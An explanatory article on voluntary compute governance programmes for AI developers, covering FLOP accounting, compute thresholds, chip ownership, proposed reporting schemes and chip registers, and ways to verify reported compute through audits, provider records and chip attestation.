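# Voluntary compute governance programmes for AI companies

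## What is a voluntary compute governance programme?

A voluntary compute governance programme is a scheme in which companies that build or host artificial intelligence (AI) agree to report how much computing power they use and what they use it for, or to let somebody else check this. The companies are not legally required to take part. A programme operator, which could be a government office, an industry body or a non-profit, runs the scheme and sets its membership rules. Researchers have proposed such programmes since about 2023, and some of the necessary tools already work, but no complete programme appears to be in operation as of December 2026.

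### Compute, FLOP and training runs

"Compute" is short for computing power. It can mean either the hardware, mainly specialised chips in data centres, or the amount of calculation that the hardware performs on a task. The unit for that amount is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

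A training run turns data into a working AI model. The developer feeds large amounts of text, images or other data through the model, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The size of the run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are, how busy they stay and how long the run lasts. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but averages 40% of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run takes 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵, operations (FLOP). MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

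Running a finished model for users, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but popular products serve hundreds of millions of people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went on inference. The balance differs between companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference on one side and research and training on the other. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went on experiments rather than final training runs. A programme that asked members only about their largest training runs would therefore miss most of what their chips do.

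A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which reporting or other duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶, so the imaginary run above would have exceeded the EU threshold but not the US one. A threshold works as a filter because developers can estimate a run's compute before it begins, and universities and small firms, whose runs fall far below it, are unaffected. Training compute does not measure how much harm a model could do, and Pistillo and colleagues want crossing a threshold to trigger only closer scrutiny.

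Thresholds also become outdated as more models exceed them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. An operator that never changed its threshold would soon receive a great many reports. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators revise the threshold over time and use other measures alongside it.

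### Who owns the chips

The companies that train the best-known models often do not own the chips they use. A compute provider is a company that owns AI data centres and either uses them itself or rents them to developers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024) deliberately include companies that supply themselves in this definition, since otherwise a company could escape a rule for providers by calling its own use internal.

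Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Because chips differ in speed, the group converts them all into "H100-equivalents", based on the H100, a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also traces which cloud companies supply which developers. The table shows these links alongside the group's estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025.

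| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Where most of the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent company, Meta |
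| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centres |

The intervals are wide because Epoch AI has to work from financial filings, analysts' estimates and scattered disclosures. Of the five companies, only OpenAI has published its capacity over several years, and it did so in units of electrical power. The top of Google DeepMind's range is two and a half times the bottom, which suggests that an honest report would add a lot to what outsiders know.

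The five estimates add up to roughly 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million, so the leading developers were using about two-fifths of the total. Cloud customers, smaller developers, Chinese companies and the large technology firms' advertising and search systems use much of the rest.

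### Why compute is governable

Compute governance means overseeing who has access to advanced computing resources and how they use them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines it in roughly this way. Bodies other than governments can also do it. Sastry and colleagues include standard-setting bodies and decision-makers inside AI companies among the "policymakers" they address, which allows for a scheme that is not backed by law.

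Sastry and colleagues start from the link between compute and capability. The compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew about 350 million-fold over thirteen years, because developers found that larger runs reliably produced better models. Anyone who knows where the largest runs are happening therefore has a good idea where the most capable models will come from. Sastry and colleagues then give four reasons why hardware is easier to oversee than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also needs.

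Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building can cover several football fields. The world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City according to The Decoder. However, a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing, and most large data centres contain mainly ordinary servers. An outsider needs help from the owner or the customer to find out what a site is running, and a reporting programme could provide that information.

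Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A voluntary programme can make less use of this property than of the other three. Its operator has no authority to cut off anyone's access to chips, and could use access as leverage only if compute providers or chip makers joined and chose to make it depend on good conduct.

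The third property is that compute can be counted, unlike the talent of a research team, because chips are physical objects with known speeds. Deciding which operations to include is harder. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns by imitating a large "teacher". Training the student may take only a modest amount of compute, although much of its ability came from the teacher's far larger training run. Compute used to generate artificial training data raises the same problem. Two developers could honestly report quite different totals for similar models, so members of a programme would need a common counting method to make their reports comparable.

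Finally, the chips come from few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues estimate that Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data centre graphics processors. Their figures date from 2020 to 2023, and the Nvidia one is now a poor guide to AI chips as a whole. Epoch AI finds that by the end of 2025 Google held more AI compute than any other company, mostly in chips it designed itself. AI chips for data centres also made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of the work by Sastry and colleagues, so a programme could concentrate on them and leave phones, games consoles and small academic clusters alone.

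Compute governance helps little with dangerous systems that need little compute, such as a specialised model trained on biological data. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and training spread over many sites would be harder to detect. The case for compute governance is strongest for the largest general-purpose models, and a voluntary programme based on it would have the same limit.

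### What counts as a programme

A voluntary compute governance programme has three defining features. It concerns compute, so members report on their chips or training runs or open them to checks. No law requires it. It has members, who join by choice and can leave. Several familiar arrangements have only one or two of these features.

A company's own safety policy may mention compute, but the company alone writes it and can change it. OpenAI likewise chose which figures to publish on its electrical capacity, and in what form. A general safety pledge has several signatories but may not cover compute. For instance, the White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

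It is harder to say whether contract conditions are voluntary. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, suggested that Britain's public computing service for AI research should attach conditions to larger allocations, such as showing responsible use or accepting outside review. No law would force researchers to agree, but those who refused would not get the larger allocation. A cloud company that wrote reporting duties into its rental terms would put its customers in much the same position. A useful test is to call an arrangement voluntary if a company that leaves loses only its membership and some of its reputation, and contractually enforced if the company loses its computing power.

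A legal duty, such as the one attached to the EU's threshold, applies to companies whether or not they agree to it. Legal duties and voluntary programmes can overlap, since a developer might have to report a figure to a regulator in one country and also give it to a voluntary programme in another.

The idea of a voluntary programme arose largely from gaps in the law. Pistillo and colleagues recount that in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. The EU's rule is in force but covers only one market.

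### Who could run it and who could join

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone propose a government office with a small team of one policy manager and two technical experts. The team could pass what it learned to regulators and security advisers. Members might therefore worry that a frank report would be used as evidence against them, so Mulani and Whittlestone suggest a promise to limit how officials may use the information, perhaps with some protection from liability.

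An industry body would win companies' confidence more easily. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers whose *Issue Brief* already gives guidance on measuring training compute, but companies would then be setting the rules for their own reports. A non-profit could be independent of both sides, and Epoch AI's estimates show how much one can learn without any company's cooperation. To learn more, it would have to persuade developers to trust it with commercial secrets, and it would have no official standing.

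Each kind of member would bring different knowledge. Developers know what a training run is for and what their safety tests found. Compute providers know less about any one run but see many customers. They hold billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate its compute. Providers cannot see which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues want the law to require providers to keep and check such records. A voluntary programme would use the same data without that obligation.

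Chip makers could help build a chip register, a record of which organisation owns or rents which AI chips. Their sales records would only be a starting point, because a chip maker may deliver to a firm that assembles servers, as Epoch AI points out, and never deal with the company that uses the chips.

Coverage depends a good deal on which companies join. On Epoch AI's figures, a programme with only the five developers in the table would cover about two-fifths of the world's AI compute, while one with the five largest owners would cover about 71%. But the owners' reports would be less detailed. The best arrangement would probably include both groups, so that the operator could compare what a developer reports with what the developer's compute provider has billed.

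### What exists today

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on measurement, the billing records that compute providers already keep, and Epoch AI's public estimates would each be useful to a programme. None of them is itself a programme, because none has members who report their compute to an operator.

Two government arrangements come close. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding, and it allows for a new programme of technical information sharing. However, it covers only one company, and its section on technical exchange mentions capabilities and security risks but not compute. The US federal government has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems, in support of an executive order of June 2, 2026. Reviews under the framework examine the models themselves. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re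 Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president on September 9 to release the framework, which the government had not yet published. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether it includes some reporting of compute. They also cannot rule out private arrangements between companies and governments, so one can say only that no full programme is publicly visible.

The other programmes are only proposals. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip register as an idea for the future. Mulani and Whittlestone's proposed British pilot, in which companies would voluntarily report compute and test results to a government office, is the closest to a complete design. Whittlestone and colleagues separately recommended a voluntary reporting pilot as a first step towards compulsory reporting. Neither pilot appears to have started.

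## What would a member company have to do?

Under the existing proposals, developers would report on their large training runs, and owners of AI chips would help keep a register up to date. The training run reports are more demanding, because a developer has to add up its compute in a way that others can compare.

### The joint response of 2023

Whittlestone and colleagues recommended their voluntary pilot in 2023, in a short response to the British government's Future of Compute Review, which had examined the country's need for computing power. The pilot would be for companies "particularly committed to responsible development", and Whittlestone and colleagues believed there would be several. They did not specify what a report should contain or which office should receive it. A compulsory scheme would follow for training runs above a very high threshold, and companies might later need a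 licence for those runs.

OpenAI publicly supported the response. Girish Sastry, one of the five people who signed it, worked at OpenAI, and the notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that took part, lists OpenAI as a joint publisher. The response also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. This shows that a leading developer was willing to support the idea in public at the time, but it did not commit OpenAI to file a report.

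### Training run reports

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a much fuller design later in 2023, after interviewing policy researchers, British officials and staff at leading AI companies. Their pilot would cover only new foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that exceed some level of compute or general ability, though they give no figure for either. The ability criterion would bring in a model that took little compute to train but turned out to be unusually capable.

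For each such model, the developer would file a training run report with two parts. The first would cover compute: the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how the developer connected them, where they are and who provides them. The second would describe what the model can do and its intended uses, and list every evaluation the developer had run, with the results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or weapon design. It would also state who took part in the testing and what safeguards they used. The compute part should take little work to produce, since a developer has to plan and budget for its chips anyway.

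The developer would file increasingly complete versions of its report before training, during training, before release and after release. Mulani and Whittlestone would like the first version at least a month before training starts and the pre-release version at least a month before release. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends nearly the same timing for notification under the EU's AI Act, with a first notice three to four weeks before training, when the developer has settled how much compute to allocate, and fuller notices once training ends and once the model is final.

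A report filed before training can contain forecasts but not test results, because the model does not exist yet. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists the developer's expected start and end dates, compute in FLOP and level of ability, along with a description of the training data (for instance, how much of it is biological sequence data). An operator that kept these forecasts could later see how well each developer had predicted its own models.

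Only a few trusted members of the government team would see the full reports. The team and the companies would agree in advance on rules for sharing information, perhaps modelled on the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity agencies use to label how widely a recipient may share something. Mulani and Whittlestone take the risk of leaks to competitors seriously, but they think a small unit with strong security would be unlikely to cause them.

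They also worry that reporting could discourage testing. A company that has to hand over every result has a reason not to run a test that might go badly, and a member that finds a danger will appear worse than one that never looked for it. Besides the promise to limit how officials use the information, the report itself might help a little, since it has to describe the size and scope of the testing, and an experienced reader would notice if a developer had done very little.

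Even without the pilot, much of the report's content soon appeared in official guidance. Leading AI companies published their safety policies at the government's request on 27 October 2023, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and the government issued its own list of good practices the same day. Under that list, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, developers would share the maximum compute they plan to use, its location and its provider before training begins. They would provide updates during training and, at release, add the compute they expect to need for running the model, among other things. The guidance was voluntary, and it referred only to "relevant government authorities" as recipients because governments were still deciding which bodies those should be.

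### Who sees which part

In the British pilot, companies report only to the government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds other developers and independent experts from universities and civil society. Several of the people who wrote it worked at Google DeepMind, so the framework reflects some knowledge of what a developer might accept.

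Only government would receive information about how a company builds its models, including its compute, training hardware, cloud providers and data centre locations. All three audiences would receive test results and reports of accidents, near misses and safety measures. Accident reports would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's design, data and compute. A company could also choose which government bodies receive information, for example by sending evidence of a dangerous biological ability only to the agency that deals with biosecurity.

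Other developers would receive information only if they contributed some themselves. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity, and they intend it to attract members and keep out free riders, who would learn from others' reports without filing any. Reciprocity would work only if the programme covered more than compute. Compute figures go only to government, so members of a compute-only programme would have nothing to exchange.

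Kolt and colleagues expect companies to hesitate, partly because of trade secrets, bad publicity, lawsuits and the fear that competitors will stay out. To limit bad publicity, the operator could remove a company's name before passing a report to other developers and experts, although readers might still recognise the company from the tests it ran. To reassure companies about their competitors, all of them could commit in advance and pay into a fund that would return the money in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues list protection from lawsuits among the measures that need regulation, so a private operator could promise to keep a report confidential but not to protect the company from liability for its contents.

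### Keeping a chip register

A chip register follows hardware rather than projects, so it would also cover companies that have not announced any large training run. Adam Jones proposed one in May 2024, in an article that LessWrong's *compute governance* page lists along with a separate report on chip registration from the previous month. An international non-profit would run the register under the name OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that most AI developers use.) It would have to record four kinds of event:

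- **Registration.** The manufacturer gives each new chip a unique identifier and sends it to the register. Ordinary serial numbers would do at first. A cryptographic key built into the chip would be much harder to forge.
- **Transfer.** When somebody sells a chip, the buyer confirms it, since a seller could otherwise pretend to have passed the chip on. The register should receive the change within about a week. Companies prove their identity when they open an account, and have to name the real owners behind any shell company.
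- **Rental.** A cloud company reports who is renting its chips, also within about a week, and later adds the end date. Without this step the register would show Microsoft's or Amazon's chips but not which developer was using them.
- **Disposal.** Owners report chips that they have destroyed or lost, or that thieves have taken. A large loss might lead to an investigation, because an owner could report chips as scrapped and go on using them.

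Small purchases by people unlikely to train a dangerous model, such as gamers, would no longer be tracked, though a record of the sale would remain.

For most members, these duties would be routine paperwork. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends compulsory chip rules on similar grounds, comparing them to the American rules for medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make those medicines register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies face similar checks. The comparison is useful for judging the burden on companies but less useful for judging the loss of secrecy, because a chip register would reveal how fast each company was expanding.

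OHGOOD would nevertheless make everything public by default, so that researchers could use the data and owners would find it harder to hide chips. Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, would show hardware details only to governments. OHGOOD also considers restricting access, for instance to governments or approved organisations, and acknowledges that publishing locations could help thieves or saboteurs. Companies would probably accept a register more readily if it published each owner's total but kept the addresses confidential.

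To encourage accurate records, OHGOOD could use a refundable deposit of about 5% of a chip's cost. The manufacturer would pay it when producing the chip, and whoever owned the chip afterwards would get the money back, perhaps in five equal yearly payments. The deposit on a $40,000 chip would be $2,000, refunded at $400 a year, and the deposit on a cluster of 16,000 such chips would be $32 million. Random checks would catch false entries, and the owners responsible would lose part of the deposit. If nobody claimed a payment, the operator would know that a chip might be missing.

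Only chip makers need to agree to the deposit, so it is simpler to set up than a treaty. Customers might also learn something about a company from its willingness to tie up money it could lose. But a chip maker that joined alone would have to raise its prices or absorb the cost, while its rivals would do neither. OHGOOD's other enforcement methods, such as national penalties or cutting off a company's supply of chips, would not be voluntary.

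### Counting the compute of one training run

A training run report has to contain a compute figure, and there are two common ways to get one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both for companies covered by the EU's AI Act, and a voluntary programme could adopt the same methods.

One method starts from the model. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 400 billion parameters, or weights, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the software then needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter per token:

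C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Here C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The example is invented but realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the main training phase of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula overestimates their compute unless the developer counts only the parameters in use.

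The other method starts from the hardware, like the earlier calculation for 10,000 chips, and multiplies their number (N), the running time in seconds (L), their top speed (H) and the average share of that speed in use (U). If the developer has 16,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they average 40% of that speed, the length of the run follows from the first result:

L = C ÷ (N × H × U) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days

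The developer's records should then show about 25 million chip-hours. If they show twice as many, the operator has a reason to ask what else the chips were doing. A member that gave a month's notice would file its first report about 95 days before the end of such a run.

In practice the two methods rarely agree this well. *Training Compute Thresholds* compares 23 pairs of estimates and finds that they differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so an operator should not treat a modest gap as a sign of cheating. It recommends that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the hardware method had given 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example, the reported figure would be about 4.2 × 10²⁵. The European Commission lets companies use either method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size matter only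 for models close to a threshold. For the invented model, the range would be about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below 10²⁶.

### Work that is hard to count

The choice of what to include can change the total much more. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count all the compute they use to develop a model, including compute for versions they train and then abandon. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum's guidance for leaving out abandoned versions, because a developer could then move much of its work into categories that are not counted.

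Casper and colleagues' main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They say that much of the model's ability came through distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and that the reported figure did not include the cost of training R1. They would count the teacher model's compute as well, but the European Commission would not. The Commission also leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments, though it includes the compute for generating private training data, even for examples the developer throws away.

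Both sets of rules exempt some safety work. The Commission leaves out all evaluations that do not improve the model. Casper and colleagues exempt work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society. They want a written justification that an auditor can examine, because companies might otherwise describe ordinary improvements as safety work. Without an exemption, a developer in a reporting programme could cross a threshold because it tested its model thoroughly.

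The table applies the two sets of rules to the invented model, with further invented figures for the work around it.

| Work | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Included by the European Commission? | Included by Casper and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training data, most of it thrown away | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Another version of the model, later abandoned | 0.5 | Probably not | Yes |
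| Training the developer's own, unreleased teacher model | 8.0 | No | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 0.1 | No | No |
| **Total** | **12.6** | **4.0** | **12.5** |

An honest developer could therefore report either 4.0 × 10²⁵ or 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same model. If the programme's reporting threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would have to report the model only under the rules that give the higher figure.

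Casper and colleagues would also not count the compute behind a teacher model that the developer downloaded for free from another company, because the compute behind open models is often impossible to trace and everybody else can use those models. They make an exception for models that the developer released shortly before, perhaps within six months, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero.

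Companies can also find it difficult to decide which compute counts as training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* includes the practice games because they depended on the program's state at the time and would have been of little use for training anything else.

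A voluntary programme can start before settling all these disputes. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports, in which the developer lists each activity and explains its estimates and exemptions. An operator could then calculate the total under several sets of rules, and change the rules later without asking members to start again. Itemising would mean more work for members and put more detail about their methods on file. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes reducing the burden by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20% of the total.

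### Why compute is an imperfect guide to risk

Even a perfect count would lose its meaning over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Another developer could match the invented model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 14 months at the slowest rate, or in less than four months at the fastest. An operator that wanted to keep track of models with a certain level of ability would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would eventually be asking for reports from companies with small clusters that nobody monitors.

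Models can also become more capable after the main training phase. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Training Compute Thresholds* describes a small model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% extra compute. Small models that improve on one test in this way still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones, so the original training still matters.

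A model also uses compute while answering. A developer can let it reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute when answering. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a model could stay far below a training threshold and do the same things as one above it. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the existing legal thresholds it reviews attaches any duty to the compute used in answering. A voluntary programme could ask about it sooner than a legislature could, for instance by adopting the British guidance's request that developers state how much compute they expect to need to run their models.

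### Compute as a first filter

Training compute is still useful as a filter, mainly because developers can estimate it before anyone can test the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that other measures do worse when the figure must be available before release and outsiders must be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and abilities but considers it the most appropriate one for now, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also used training compute to help choose which systems to test, but warned that this measure could miss some.

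Falling compute requirements weaken a compute threshold less when it is used to select models for scrutiny than when it is used to measure danger. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger and better models rather than cheaper ones, so the most capable models are still likely to be among those trained with the most compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* therefore recommends using a threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced current models, and suggests setting it at, for example, one-tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then rise as that run grew. It would miss older abilities as they spread to smaller companies, so covering those would require a second criterion for inclusion, such as Mulani and Whittlestone's criterion of general ability.

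## How could outsiders check what members report?

A programme operator can check a reported compute figure in four main ways. It can test whether the company's own statement is consistent, send an auditor to read the company's records, or compare the figure with the compute provider's billing and usage data. It can also collect attestations, which are statements that a chip signs with a secret cryptographic key built in by its manufacturer. The table lists these checks from weakest to strongest.

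| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the operator must trust | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's statement | The developer's own measurements | A compute figure | The developer | Anything the developer leaves out |
| Audit | Contracts, invoices and logs, perhaps a site visit | An auditor's opinion of the figure | The auditor and whoever wrote the documents | Anything the auditor has agreed not to pass on |
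| Provider's records | Chips rented, hours used, power and network data | An upper limit on compute and the probable type of work | The compute provider | Code, training data and model weights |
| Attestation | Signed measurements from each chip | A pass or fail for each chip, and perhaps later some facts about the work | The chip maker and whoever checks the signatures | Code, training data and model weights |

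### The company's own statement

Existing rules depend heavily on checking what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published in April 2026, compares arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK. None had an independent technical way to confirm that reported figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Heim and colleagues warn that companies have growing incentives to obscure their results.

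A programme's operator can partly check a compute statement by asking the member to calculate the figure twice, once from the model and once from the hardware. A careless error or a clumsy lie will probably make the two figures differ. But the member supplies both, so it could make them match if it planned the deception.

### An auditor's reading of the records

An auditor looks at documents the company would have produced anyway. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how auditors could confirm that exported chips are where their licences allow. The auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces each one through contracts, shipping papers and the data centre's intake records. For a training run, the equivalent documents would be rental contracts, invoices and the cluster's job logs.

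Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, because companies can forge papers or hide behind obscure corporate structures. They rate site inspections as high, but these are expensive and intrusive. Inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with a list of what should be there, and even this can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, replaced machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the identity of everyone they meet and test that the equipment runs.

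A cheaper method is for an auditor to direct a video tour of the site, although a determined company might fake the footage with AI. Another is to ask the owner, at short notice, to send back a particular chip. Nobody currently uses such return requests to enforce export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald expect them to be highly effective.

Ordinary audits may work better on volunteers than on smugglers, because a company that could decline to join a programme has less reason to stage a fake data centre. A larger limitation is that inspectors can confirm that chips exist but learn little about what the chips have computed.

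### The compute provider's records

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects developers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information on who used which hardware and for how long. As a verifier, it compares what customers declared with what the hardware did. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off access for customers that break the rules.

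A voluntary programme would mainly need compute providers to keep records and verify what members report. Enforcement would depend on the provider's rental terms. Good security would make it safer for developers to let a provider hold more information. However, Heim and colleagues think that current security measures stop opportunistic attackers but would almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers.

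The simplest check uses the bill. The developer in the previous section's example reported 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider would have billed it for about 25 million chip-hours on 16,000 chips. If every chip had run at its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second the whole time, the total would have been:

25 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Billing data gives the provider an upper limit on the compute used in a run. If that limit is below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider could confirm that the run stayed under the threshold without knowing anything about the model. According to Heim and colleagues, customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter this data. To estimate the actual amount of compute used, the provider needs hardware measurements, such as how busy the chips were, how much data passed through their memory or how much power they drew. Some providers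 already collect these measurements.

Usage data can also indicate the type of work. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, and they exchange data with each other in regular patterns but communicate little with the internet. Heim and colleagues describe software that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. The software is also unproven against customers who disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if every false alarm went to a regulator. The operator of a voluntary programme could tolerate more errors, because it would normally respond to an alarm by asking the member about it.

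Heim and colleagues suggest combining the software with declarations. A customer would state what it intends to do with a large cluster, the provider's software would check whether the usage matches that statement, and staff would look into doubtful cases.

A developer can weaken all of these checks by splitting a run among several providers, much as money launderers split a large payment into small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, for BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, a developer could have hidden the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP, with each provider seeing only its own part. An operator that received records from several providers could add the parts together, which is a good reason to recruit as many providers as possible.

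### When the provider and the developer are tied

The provider's records are useful because they come from a second company. But Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI get most or all of their chips from a parent company or their own data centres, so a provider's confirmation would be another statement from the same company. These three use just over half of the five leading developers' compute, according to the Epoch AI estimates given earlier.

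Renting compute does not entirely remove the problem, because some providers have invested in their customers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Such a provider gains when its customer's model succeeds, and could lose money and business by reporting a discrepancy. Heim and colleagues note that competition authorities in the US and Britain have already scrutinised these relationships. Their definition of a compute provider includes companies that supply their own compute, but that gives outsiders no new reason to believe those companies' records.

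An independent auditor could read the provider's raw logs instead of accepting a summary. Avellar and Grunewald list audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies supply to customers as a new method of medium effectiveness. If the provider and developer are the same company, the auditor could also compare its internal logs with outside documents, such as electricity bills and chip invoices.

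### Attestation by the chips

Attestation reduces the need to trust whoever runs the data centre. The chip maker places a secret key in each chip during manufacture. When somebody requests an attestation, the chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with that key. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values the maker expects. A counterfeit chip cannot produce a valid signature, and altered firmware produces different measurements.

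Basic attestation could confirm that a member's 16,000 chips were genuine and had approved firmware, but not how large a training run was. To show that, developers would need a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner. A developer could run a measuring program inside it and release only a signed answer, such as whether total compute stayed below a threshold or what result a safety test gave.

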